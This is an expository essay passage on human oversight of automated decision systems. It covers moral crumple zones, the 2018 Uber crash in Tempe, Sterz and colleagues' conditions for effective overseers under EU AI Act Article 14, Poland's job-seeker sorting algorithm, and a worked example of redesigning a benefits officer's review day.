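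People also want someone to answer for a decision, and here a required reviewer can do harm. The anthropologist Madeleine Elish named the problem in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argued that the human operator closest to an automated system's failure may absorb the blame for it, even if they had little power to prevent it, and that this protects the technology and the company behind it. Chiodo and colleagues warn that a faulty system can then remain in use because everyone blames the operator.

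In March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, while its safety driver was watching a television programme on her phone. American accident investigators criticised her distraction and found that Uber's design did too little to ensure that she was paying attention. Prosecutors did not charge the company, and in 2023 the driver pleaded guilty to endangerment. She was partly to blame because she chose to watch the programme, but Uber had given her a task that vigilance research suggests people do badly. A more conscientious driver might also have reacted too late after hours in which nothing happened.

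Chiodo and colleagues argue that giving people a larger part in a decision involves an unavoidable trade-off between understanding the system's reasoning and knowing who is responsible. A person who only chooses from a final list learns little about how the system produced it, but her part in the decision is fairly clear. If she and the system work through the problem together, each exchange shows her some of its reasoning, but it is harder to tell afterwards who caused a mistake.

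### What effective oversight would look like on a working day

Sterz and colleagues propose that an overseer needs real power, knowledge, self-control and suitable intentions to reduce risk effectively. In their view, the first three together make her morally responsible for the outcome. It follows that an overseer without real power, knowledge or self-control is not morally responsible, even if her job description says she is.

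| Condition | Closest match in Article 14 | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| *Causal power*: she can change the outcome | Override the output, stop the system | Her manager discourages overrides |
| *Epistemic access*: she knows enough about the case and the system | Understand its limits, interpret its output | She has no time to read the file |
| *Self-control*: she can make a decision and carry it out | Partly, in the awareness of automation bias | She is exhausted or bored |
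| *Fitting intentions*: she wants to reduce the risk | Almost none | Her employer rewards speed |

The conditions are useful for finding out why a reviewer catches so few errors, but they do not measure how many the reviewer catches. Sterz and colleagues also leave open how much of each condition is enough. From 2014 to 2019, Poland's employment service used an algorithm that sorted job seekers into three groups. Its advisers had formal authority to change the result, but according to the EDPS, they had heavy workloads, little training and no clear guidance on when to override, and some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides. The software itself might largely comply with Article 14. The failures were in how the office managed its advisers, where Article 26's requirement of authority and support would apply.

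A hypothetical benefits officer must approve or reject 120 AI-drafted decisions in an eight-hour day, or one every four minutes. Six of the drafts (5%) contain an error. Reading a file properly takes 12 minutes, so even without a break she could read only 40 of them, and if she picked those at random she would see about two of the six errors. Her office judges her by the number of cases she closes, and approving a draft takes one click while rejecting it requires a written report. By mid-afternoon she has approved dozens of sound drafts in a row and expects the next to be sound too.

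This officer is formally allowed to override any decision, but she lacks the time to work out which ones to override, and her targets give her a reason not to look. Training her about automation bias would not give her more time or change her targets. Her name would still be on the approval if an error came to light.

A better day might start with an hour of deciding five cases without seeing the AI's drafts. She could then spend six hours reading 30 drafted decisions and their files, and use the last hour for breaks and writing up her reasons. She would have to explain approvals in a sentence too, so that rejecting a draft no longer took more work than approving it. Her manager would judge her by the planted errors she caught and by how well her reasons held up on appeal.

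She would deal with 35 cases in that day instead of 120, so the office would need four officers to handle all 120. If it employed only one, 85 decisions a day would go out without a person judging them, and about four of those would be wrong. The office would then have to establish that the law allows fully automated decisions of this kind, tell the people affected how their case was decided, and give them a quick way to reach an officer who could change the decision.
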